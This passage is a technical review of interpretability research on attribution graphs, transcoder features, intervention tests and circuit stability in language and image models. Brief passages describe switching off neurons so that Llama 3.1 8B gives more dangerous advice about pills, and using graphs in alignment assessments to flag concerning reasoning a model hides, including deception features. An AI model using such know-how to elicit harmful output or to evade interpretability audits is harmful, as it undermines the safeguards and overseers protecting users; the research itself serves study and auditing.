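Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes because they are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes one feature because it is active on his name, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

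This flexibility can lead to circular reasoning, because a diagram is not evidence for a story if the researcher grouped its features to fit that story. The labels can also be wrong. In a study of two-digit addition, the researchers could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums and see exactly what it did. The plots showed that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most concepts can't be checked this completely, and the researchers expect labelling to be harder for, say, dozens of slightly different refusal features.

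Supernodes also make prompts hard to compare. Different members of a category may be active on different prompts, so two supernodes called "say a capital" may share few features or none.

### Automating the grouping

Probe prompting replaces some of this judgement with fixed rules. The version of the method described earlier had no interventions, but Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, added them. The program assigns each feature one of four roles, depending on where it is most active in variations on the original prompt:

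- a detector for one particular word, if the feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the variations
- a detector for a family of related words
- a relationship feature, with activity spread across the prompt
- a "say X" feature, which peaks on small words such as "is" or "the" just before a content word

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature in the Dallas graph looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the prompt variations it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

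For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes and a completeness of 0.70. The comparison favours the program because it kept over twenty times as many features.

A better test is to swap answers. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Dallas as the target, the swap worked for 40 of the 49 other states using automatic supernodes and for 38 using human-made ones. Only the target's supernodes were human-made in the second case, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs. The automatic method succeeded on 72.8% of all 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. It succeeded on 77.8%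 of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

In these rates, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works after a search for the right strength. The random features got the same search, so the advantage over them is real. But a swap can succeed by amplifying features that promote the answer directly, so success is weak evidence that the intermediate groups, such as "Texas", are correct. Birardi and Paulo also acknowledge that they tuned the thresholds on pilot graphs without testing how much the results depend on those thresholds, and that all four domains involve two-step factual recall in English, in one model.

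*ADAG* groups neurons by their inputs and their effects on outputs. Arora and colleagues measure how similar two neurons are in each respect, set negative similarities to zero, and take the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). If two neurons respond to the same words (similarity 0.9) but push the outputs in opposite directions (−0.5), their combined similarity is zero, whereas a plain average would be 0.2. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposing effects, compared with 14–20% for standard clustering of the same measurements.

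On the Dallas prompt, setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect.

Arora and colleagues also applied *ADAG* to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. When they switched off a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills", the share of harmful replies rose from 28% to 88%, though 21% of the replies were then incoherent. Another group got the label "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers think that on this prompt it helps the model follow instructions in general. The label would have misled a reader who saw only the graph.

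### Different seeds, different features

Both methods take the units as given. If a dictionary reveals the model's own building blocks, training it again from different random starting values (another seed) should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 seeds, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extended it to transcoders. The shares of features that reappear with another seed differ enormously:

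| Dictionary | Features | Share that reappears |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, MLP layer of Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Sparse autoencoder, residual stream of GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Transcoder, one layer of Gemma 3 4B | 1 million | about 2% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models, layers and training differ too. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* varied the size while holding the model and layer constant, and found that larger transcoders added few reproducible features. The million-feature transcoder had only 22,000. Most reproducible features are close copies of single neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity count separately. The reproducible features are active more often than others, so they matter more than their 2% share of the dictionary suggests. Still, the result weakens the case for using transcoders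 instead of neurons, since a model's neurons are the same in every analysis.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features in their GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capitals or punctuation. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

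Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The researchers conclude that the dictionaries often find the same region but divide it differently. They also built dictionaries from the most reproducible features of several runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Some of the features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

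### Concepts with more than one dimension

Dictionaries could divide the same region differently because the model has no single right set of directions there. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *ADAG*) builds on a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that models can represent the months of the year as a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction in its plane represents "month".

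Imagine the twelve months evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and two dictionaries with three features each. One has features pointing at January, May and September, and the other at March, July and November. Both can reconstruct February exactly:

| Dictionary | February |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 × January + 0.58 × May |
| 2 | 1.15 × March + 0.58 × November |

The nearest features in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues require at least 0.7 for a match, so by their rule the dictionaries share no features, although they cover the same plane equally well. A graph of a prompt about February would show January and May with one dictionary, and March and November with the other. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a geometric argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) for expecting such disagreement with multi-dimensional concepts.

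Representing months on a circle contradicts the idea that each building block is a single direction with a strength, but it is compatible with the compositional assumption. Each position on the circle can mean the same month in every sentence, and "two months later" is a simple rule, a rotation by 60°.

Arithmetic provides a real example of two such descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, in patterns consistent with adding angles on a clock face. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's addition with features such as "ends in 6" and "about 30", which broadly match the clock account. They acknowledge that their features may not be the most concise description, and that some roughly periodic ones could be artefacts of an underlying circle. But they also found important features that the clock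 account doesn't cover, such as one for numbers starting with 95.

### Information that belongs to a combination

The threshold rule for transcoder features also limits how they can combine their inputs. For example, a single feature can't be active only when two numbers add up to 5 if its input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the inputs for both correct pairs exceed the threshold, the input for at least one wrong pair must too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which feed features for the sum. A graph can represent such a combination only if the dictionary has features for it.

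Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's representation belongs to a combination in this sense. They split the average representation of a word such as "walk" used as a verb into an overall mean, a part for "walk" in any use, a part for verbs in general and a remainder. The remainder would be zero if the first three parts added up to the whole representation. They consistently found a nonzero remainder in six pretrained transformers, and it grew from layer to layer.

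The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had purely additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a remainder. Its median size was only about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks, but it was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A remainder can therefore arise even when the task doesn't require one, and measuring its size doesn't show whether the model uses it.

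Arora, Liu and colleagues tested use as well as presence. They told Llama-3.1-8B that a conference runs from, for example, January 13 to March 13, and had it complete an equally long period starting on May 13. The answer, July, depends on all three months. The researchers varied the months independently, which gives 12³ = 1,728 combinations, and recorded the activation at the last token. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the three months, each activation is exactly

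φ(*A*, *B*, *C*) = mean + *h*_A + *h*_B + *h*_C + *h*_AB + *h*_BC + *h*_CA + *h*_ABC.

The January part, *h*_A, is the average over all prompts with January as the first month, minus the overall mean. The January–March part, *h*_AB, is the average over prompts with that pair, minus the mean and the two single-month parts. The three-way part is whatever remains. For example, suppose *A* and *B* can each be one of two months, and an activation is 5 when they match and 1 when they differ. The mean is 3 and the single-month parts are zero, so only the pair part, which is +2 for a match and −2 otherwise, shows whether the months match. These parts describe how an activation depends on the input, unlike the interaction terms between ablations, which describe how the output depends on the model's components.

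The researchers then intervened at one layer at a time, either removing a single part from the last token's activation or keeping only that part and the mean. They measured how often the right month was among the model's top three predictions, which was 85.4% of the time without any intervention.

| Part | Removed | Kept alone with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First and second month | Largest loss at layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
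| All three months | Sharp loss after layer 17 | Accuracy exceeds the intact model's after layer 17 |
| Either of the other pairs | Little effect | Sharp loss from about layer 15 |

So the model first works out the interval between the first two months, then combines it with the third. Removing the part for the first two months at layer 15 also prevented the three-way part from forming later. The researchers did not expect the gain from keeping only the three-way part, and they suggest that the other parts may interfere with the last few layers.

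The parts for the other two pairs also varied systematically with the interval between their months, but the model barely used them. Control experiments suggest that this pattern can arise just because two months occur in the same text. A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations might well learn features for this pattern, and those features would get sensible labels such as "two months apart".

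Some results support the compositional assumption. When the researchers replaced the part for the first two months with its counterpart from prompts about hours of the day, the model still did well. The interval apparently keeps enough of its meaning across the two subjects for later layers to use it. But most of the information that mattered was in combinations of words, so a graph with nodes for only "January", "March" and "May" would leave out the main steps. The study used raw activations and doesn't show whether a transcoder would find features for the interval. The method also needs a prompt for every combination of months, so adding a fourth month would require 20,736 prompts.

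### Whether a useful description has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose respond to their result by treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, disagreement between seeds is no more worrying than the two ways of writing February. The evidence from GPT-2 supports this view, since the unstable features individually mattered little and covered the same region in every run.

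The reply works better for some claims than others. In the calendar example, "the model uses the month to choose the answer" still holds with a different dictionary, but "the model activates January and May" doesn't. The reply would fail even for the broader kind of claim if graphs of the same prompt, built with different seeds, implied different steps or predicted different effects of the same intervention. Researchers can test this by training several transcoders, grouping each one's features by the same rules, and comparing the predictions with what the model does. The studies of GPT-2 dictionaries measured reconstruction and average prediction loss, which could stay the same even if the graphs differed in these ways.

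Readable labels are not enough to establish whether features are stable building blocks. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights can also yield plausible automatic explanations, even though these models have learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo therefore compared their supernodes with random sets of features.

The reply would also be weaker if neurons were as useful as trained features, because neurons don't depend on a seed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were clearly better than neurons, both on automatic measures of interpretability and at reconstructing MLP outputs. But their comparison discarded weakly active neurons, which may put neurons at a disadvantage. *ADAG* also produced readable groups without a trained dictionary.

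The reply is harder to defend for safety audits, because an auditor may be looking for something rare. A feature that is active on very few tokens has almost no effect on average loss, however much it matters on those tokens. If a concept such as deceiving a user got its own feature with one seed but was left in the error nodes with another, the first dictionary would be more useful to the auditor, even if both had the same average scores.

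## Testing a graph by changing the model's activations

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model's output on the graph's prompt regardless of which features it uses. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervention. They change the activations of some features, run the rest of the original model, and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

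The original model contains no transcoder features, so the researcher has to change its MLP outputs instead. Suppose an MLP output is 10, and a feature with an activation of 2 accounts for 6 of it. Setting the feature to 0 lowers the output to 4, and setting it to −2 lowers the output to −2. Researchers call this inhibiting the feature. Injecting a feature means activating one that was off.

### Swapping Texas for California

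The Dallas graph shows a two-step route to "Austin" through Texas, as well as a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues ran two inhibition experiments, and both results fit the graph. When they inhibited the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened while the Texas features hardly changed. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

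The swap tests the middle step more directly:

1. Build a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which leads to "Sacramento".
2. Find the group of features that takes the place of Texas in this graph. These are the California features.
3. Return to the Dallas prompt, inhibit the Texas features and inject the California ones.
4. Read the model's answer, which is now "Sacramento".

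Replacing the Texas features with California features changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the Texas features to produce "Austin". If it got "Austin" purely by association, the replacement shouldn't produce California's capital. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since it wouldn't favor Sacramento in particular.

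However, the swap doesn't measure how much the two-step route normally contributes. Suppose that route adds 1 to Austin's logit and the shortcut adds 4. The researcher sets the Texas features to zero and injects the California features. At normal strength, these add 1 to Sacramento's logit, so Austin still wins, 4 to 1. At five times that strength, Sacramento wins, 5 to 4, although the two-step route supplied only a fifth of Austin's original total. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections in some swaps where the new features did not represent a US state. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for this prompt.

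The swap also does not show whether the California features combine with "capital" or promote "Sacramento" by themselves. The result of inhibiting "say a capital" supports the first explanation. Another test would be to inject the same features into a prompt that asks for a state's largest city. The answer should be "Los Angeles" if the features represent the state, but still "Sacramento" if they only promote its capital.

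### Constrained patching and guaranteed agreement

Changing a cross-layer feature is complicated because the feature writes to several layers, and some of those layers respond to each other in the original model. Suppose layer 2 writes 4 and layer 3 responds by writing half as much, 2. One transcoder feature reproduces both values. If a researcher subtracts 4 from layer 2's output, layer 3's output falls to 0. Also subtracting the feature's 2 from layer 3 gives −2, which counts the same effect twice.

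Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer, say layer 5. They take the MLP outputs for the layers up to layer 5 from an undisturbed run, adjust them for the feature's new activation, and hold them at the adjusted values. The later MLPs compute their outputs as usual. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

Some agreement with the graph is now guaranteed, even if the graph is wrong about how the original model works. Suppose feature A in layer 1 has an edge of 1 to feature B in layer 3. Changing A's activation from 2 to −2 changes its contribution to B from 1 to −1, because the contribution is linear and nothing else in those layers can change. If the graph also shows B activating feature C in layer 8, the change in C does test the graph, because it depends on MLPs whose outputs were not held fixed.

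Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects after the intervention layer may differ from the prediction. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect that the graph predicts may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because these are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the transcoder encodes an activation.

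Suppose an MLP block responds when a text is in French, but the transcoder has learned a feature that responds to accents, which occur in every French text it was trained on and in no others. The transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output perfectly, and the graph shows accents activating the feature. If a researcher inhibits the accent signal just before this block, the feature's measured activation falls as predicted. But the MLP still responds to French, so the model's output doesn't change. A researcher who looked only at feature activations would think the test had confirmed the graph.

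### Transcoders that skip steps

Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a lack of mechanistic faithfulness. They point out that a transcoder could reconstruct its training data with zero error and still compute a different function on other inputs. A cross-layer transcoder has another risk because one feature can stand in for several successive steps.

The loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features described earlier is an example. It appears in the layer-by-layer graph, where the average path from input to output has a length of 3.7, and is missing from the cross-layer graph, where the average is 2.3.

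In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote. A model may therefore have to write the same information at several layers to keep it readable. A cross-layer feature can represent all of these writes as one node.

Constrained patching of that node would not expose the missing loop, because it adjusts all layers in its range together and doesn't let one respond to another. A better test would suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer only, let every later layer respond, and check whether the Copenhagen features then weaken, as the layer-by-layer graph predicts.

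### Choices that make success easier

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed whole supernodes, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the layer range with the largest effect. Many of the interventions were also much stronger than switching a feature off. Each choice has a practical justification, but together they make it easier for a graph to pass validation.

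Grouping features helps because a single feature often carries only part of a concept. In the acronym example, the "say D_" group has six features and the "say _A" group has one. Multiplying the "say _A" activation by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. Even if changing a whole group has the predicted effect, this doesn't show that every feature in it does what the group's label suggests.

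The researchers suspect that strong interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest working. But a strong intervention can push activations to values that no text would produce. The useful range can be narrow, as Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) showed with an image model in *DifFRACT*. To move a red object from left to right, they multiplied the activation of a "right" feature by a positive factor and that of a "left" feature by the negative of that factor. A factor of 3 left the composition unchanged in 98.8% of images, a factor of 10 moved the red object to the right in 85%, and a factor of 30 degraded 59 of 80 images beyond recognition.

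Checking only the direction of an intervention's effect can make a partly wrong account look right. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. One possible explanation is that the model added 9 + 9 to get the last digit and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed the last digit, as the graph predicts, but the explanation matches the exact answer only in the first case.

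Choosing the best layer introduces a selection effect. Suppose an intervention has no systematic effect, and its results at ten candidate layers vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. A researcher can correct for this by also choosing the best layer for a control intervention.

In the state-capital swaps described earlier, Birardi and Paulo gave their random features a similar allowance. They also let attention change, so none of the agreement was automatic. As a further control, they chose the features the graph ranked most influential, ignoring their labels but matching the total influence. Swaps using these features succeeded on only 4.2% of pairs, compared with 72.8% for the labelled supernodes, so the labels add information beyond the influence score.

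In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but rarely led to the intended new answer. Suppressing "Austin" is therefore weak evidence for a graph, much weaker than making the model say "Sacramento".

The location of an intervention can also serve as a control. In the rhyming experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected one for "green", repeating this at each token position in turn. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break, where the graph showed the planning.

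### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention on only some directions in an activation can be misleading even when it changes the output precisely. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that such a direction can combine two parts. The first varies with the input but has no effect downstream, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the direction uses the first part to activate the second.

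A small example has three numbers in one activation:

- *d* is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", but nothing reads it.
- *s* is always 0 on ordinary prompts, but later layers would respond to it.
- *r* is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", and is what the model uses.

The output is *r* + 2*s*. The clean activation for "Mary" is (1, 0, 1), with an output of 1. For "John" it is (−1, 0, −1), with an output of −1. The researcher now patches parts of John's activation into Mary's:

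| Patched part | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *d* only | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *s* only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *d* and *s*, each in full | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between *d* and *s* | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch changes the answer completely, although *r*, the only route the model normally uses, stays at its value for "Mary". Along the diagonal, a difference in *d* counts as a difference in both *d* and *s*, so replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers both by 1. This gives *s* a value it has on neither prompt. Patching the larger space that contains the diagonal has no effect, which is a useful warning sign.

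Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the IOI task and in factual recall. They also presented a successful example of patching a direction, and did not conclude that researchers should give up the method. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated.

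The reply is a reason not to dismiss every result of this kind, but the arithmetic of the toy example still holds. Showing that an intervention *can* control an output does not prove that the model normally produces the output that way. A researcher can get better evidence on this question by splitting the direction into its parts and checking whether the part that affects the output also varies on ordinary prompts.

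A search for a direction that changes the answer is especially prone to this problem, because it accepts any direction that works, including one that acts through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text. Transcoder training doesn't select features for their effect on one answer, which should reduce the risk. But injecting features at several times their usual strength could still activate such a pathway.

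### How well graphs predict perturbations overall

Case studies test a few chosen claims, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. These changes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features.

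A Spearman correlation measures how closely the orders of two lists match, from 1 for the same order to about 0 for unrelated lists. It ignores the sizes of the differences, so predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 would match measured effects of 1, 10 and 1,000 perfectly. This test also used absolute values, so a prediction that one feature strengthens another could count as a success even if the first feature weakened the second. Each ablation held three layers fixed with constrained patching, which guaranteed some of the agreement. The result supports using a graph to decide which connections to examine first, but it is little evidence that the graph predicts the right amount of change.

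In a second test, which did measure amounts, the researchers applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model at one token position, with attention fixed in both. They then compared the resulting changes in activations layer by layer. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4.

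Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the changes, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. The error also reflects their sizes. For example, if the original model's activation changes by (10, 0) and the replacement's by (8, 6), both changes have a length of 10. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, an angle of about 37°. The squared distance between them is 2² + 6² = 40, which is 0.4 of the original change's squared length of 100. So at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is sizeable even when the two changes are the same size.

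The mismatch grows in later layers. The directions diverge gradually, but the sizes can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed, while the original model rescales its activations after a disturbance. They conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after the disturbance, but much less well many layers later.

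Larger transcoders did not fix the mismatch. They reconstructed ordinary activations better, but their directions were slightly less faithful and their errors in size were larger. Separate transcoders for each layer were about as faithful in direction as the cross-layer ones. The separate transcoders had less error after one layer, but in the largest versions their error then accumulated slightly faster. Skipping layers is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

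These results seem to conflict with the successful case studies because the two kinds of test measure different things. A strong intervention on a group of features only has to push the logit for "Sacramento" above the others to change the answer from "Austin". The second systematic test compares the whole change in the activations, including parts that hardly affect the answer.

### Repeating the test on an image model

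Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention, and the researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of the model's layers. Each graph explains the input to one chosen feature at one step rather than a whole image.

The test covered 86 graphs and used the 30 most influential features in each, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. Each feature was ablated at one position in the original model while the rest of the model ran normally, and the changes in the inputs to the other 29 features were measured. The mean Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.676 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.545 for those that explain a text feature. Correlations for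 single graphs ranged from 0.323 to 0.895.

Mazur and colleagues consider the image result comparable to the 0.72 from language models. Their test was harder in one respect, because they did not hold layers fixed after the ablation. But all 86 graphs came from their own case studies, so they aren't a random sample. The graphs were better at identifying the strongest links than at ranking the weaker ones. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ in measured effect by a factor of ten or more.

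The researchers also tested whether a graph helps to choose features for an intervention. The model tends to draw some objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, as with "a white stop sign". They suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, varying only how they chose the companions. An annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them. Each row below covers 240 images:

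| Intervention | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Companions often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Companions from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in colour over simple co-activation was not statistically significant. It did less damage to the objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was not significant either. The graph did better on two other image models, though those results rely only on the vision-language model's labels. On "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the features from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images, apparently because being red is part of how the model represents a strawberry.

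One of their failures shows why sensible labels aren't enough. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", they found text features for emptiness, and a graph linked these features to one another. When they amplified these features, the cat was absent from 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it from all 80 images. The model represented the negation, but that representation had little influence on the image.

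### Graphs in model assessments

Anthropic tried attribution graphs in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that their methods can sometimes flag concerning reasoning that a model's response doesn't reveal. To support such a flag, an assessor could inhibit the features behind it and check that the response changes as predicted. They could also check that inhibiting random features, with the same choice of strength and layer, doesn't have the same effect. These results would be good evidence that the features can influence the response on that prompt.

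Predicting how much changing those features would alter the model's behaviour is harder, because it requires the right effect sizes many layers later, where agreement was worst in the systematic tests. The cosine and error figures also come from an 18-layer research model, so the assessor would have to measure them again on the model being assessed.

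## Checking the result on new samples and rephrased prompts

Intervening on a prompt tests whether an explanation holds for that prompt, but not whether the researcher would have reached the same explanation with other prompts. For a circuit, that depends on how much the edge scores vary across prompts. A circuit is an estimate because it is based on scores averaged over a sample of prompts. Another sample gives slightly different averages, which can change whether an edge near the threshold is included.

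### Three edges near a threshold

Suppose a researcher measures three edges on four prompts and keeps every edge with an average effect of at least 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The circuit consists of A and B. To estimate how it might change with another sample, the researcher can redraw the prompts with repeats, as described earlier. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling. Three draws might give:

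| Prompts drawn | A | B | C | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | A and B |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.20 | A and C |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.73 | B |

The average Jaccard index over the three pairs of circuits is 0.28. If nine more edges scored far above 1 on every prompt, the average would rise to 0.83, although A, B and C would be as uncertain as before. A single overlap figure therefore doesn't show how uncertain a particular edge is. The researcher can show this by reporting the share of bootstrap samples whose circuit includes the edge.

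Larger samples make an edge's average score more precise. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or about 1.6% of the mean. An edge with a mean score 10% above the threshold would almost never drop out of the circuit, but one only 1% above it would drop out in about a quarter of samples. The circuit's stability therefore depends on how many edges lie that close to the threshold.

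### How much standard circuits change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports how much an edge's effect varies across prompts in GPT-2 small, on IOI and on completing a span of years. With exact patching, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With EAP, which estimates the effect from gradients, it often exceeded the mean, although EAP's scores were generally smaller and less spread out in absolute terms. The exact scores vary because an edge can matter more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. The extra relative variation under EAP comes from the approximation.

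The researchers then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on the same two tasks and on verb agreement. They varied the data in three ways. The last column of the table averages their results over only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover:

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error | Mean Jaccard index, shared combinations |
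|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% | 0.43 |
| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% | 0.80 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. An index of 0.561 means that two 100-edge circuits share about 72 edges.

Resampling old prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones, which is odd. The researchers suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But in theory, two bootstrap samples differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so sampling noise alone can't explain the gap. The data sets probably differed in another respect, such as size or content. Another sign of this is the circuit error, which for the base version of Llama on IOI was 66% in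 the bootstrap test and 15% with new data sets. The table is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Below that, researchers should add a caveat about the circuit's structure. Of the eight combinations of model and task in the bootstrap test, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed, scoring 1.00 with a circuit that usually had a single edge. Researchers should also report accuracy alongside stability, because the verb-agreement circuits in the two Llama models scored 0.66 and 0.69 for stability but disagreed with the full model on 75–80% of prompts.

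### The same prompts with different settings

Circuits can also change when the prompts stay the same. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, one EAP-IG circuit was built with summed scores and average replacement values, and another with median scores and replacement values from corrupted prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, with three in common, so their Jaccard index was 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, the index would have been 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI, an EAP-IG circuit of six edges shared one edge with a nine-edge circuit from a method that averages only the two end-point gradients, giving an index of 0.071.

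Nearly disjoint circuits may have similar errors because none of them has much effect on the output, rather than because the model has many equally good circuits. In that case, we can learn little about the model from their low overlap. The IOI results suggest this explanation. Five circuits with between 3 and 12 edges, all tested with values from corrupted prompts, had the same circuit error of 69% and the same KL divergence to two significant figures, as we would expect if the replaced activations determined the output.

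The result for GPT-2 small on the year task is more useful. The researchers varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common, from a late MLP block to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. So nearly all edges were absent from every circuit, a few appeared in most circuits, and the rest varied from circuit to circuit.

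In another test on GPT-2 small, the researchers corrupted prompts with random noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the standard deviation of their overlap (Jaccard index) was largest relative to its mean at a strength of about 0.2. The components that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond when a word becomes unrecognisable, so each strength tests something somewhat different. The researchers recommend reporting results over a range of strengths. A circuit that appears at only one strength may depend on that strength.

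### Separate circuits for different sentence structures

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by using their conductance method, CEAP, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in different templates. The circuits were large enough to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. They fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template for verb agreement in Pythia-160M and for IOI in both models.

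These templates differ in grammatical structure as well as phrasing. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with the first noun, "senators", while after "The teachers the parent" it has to agree with the second, "parent". A model could need different attention heads for the two constructions even if it represents singular and plural in the same way.

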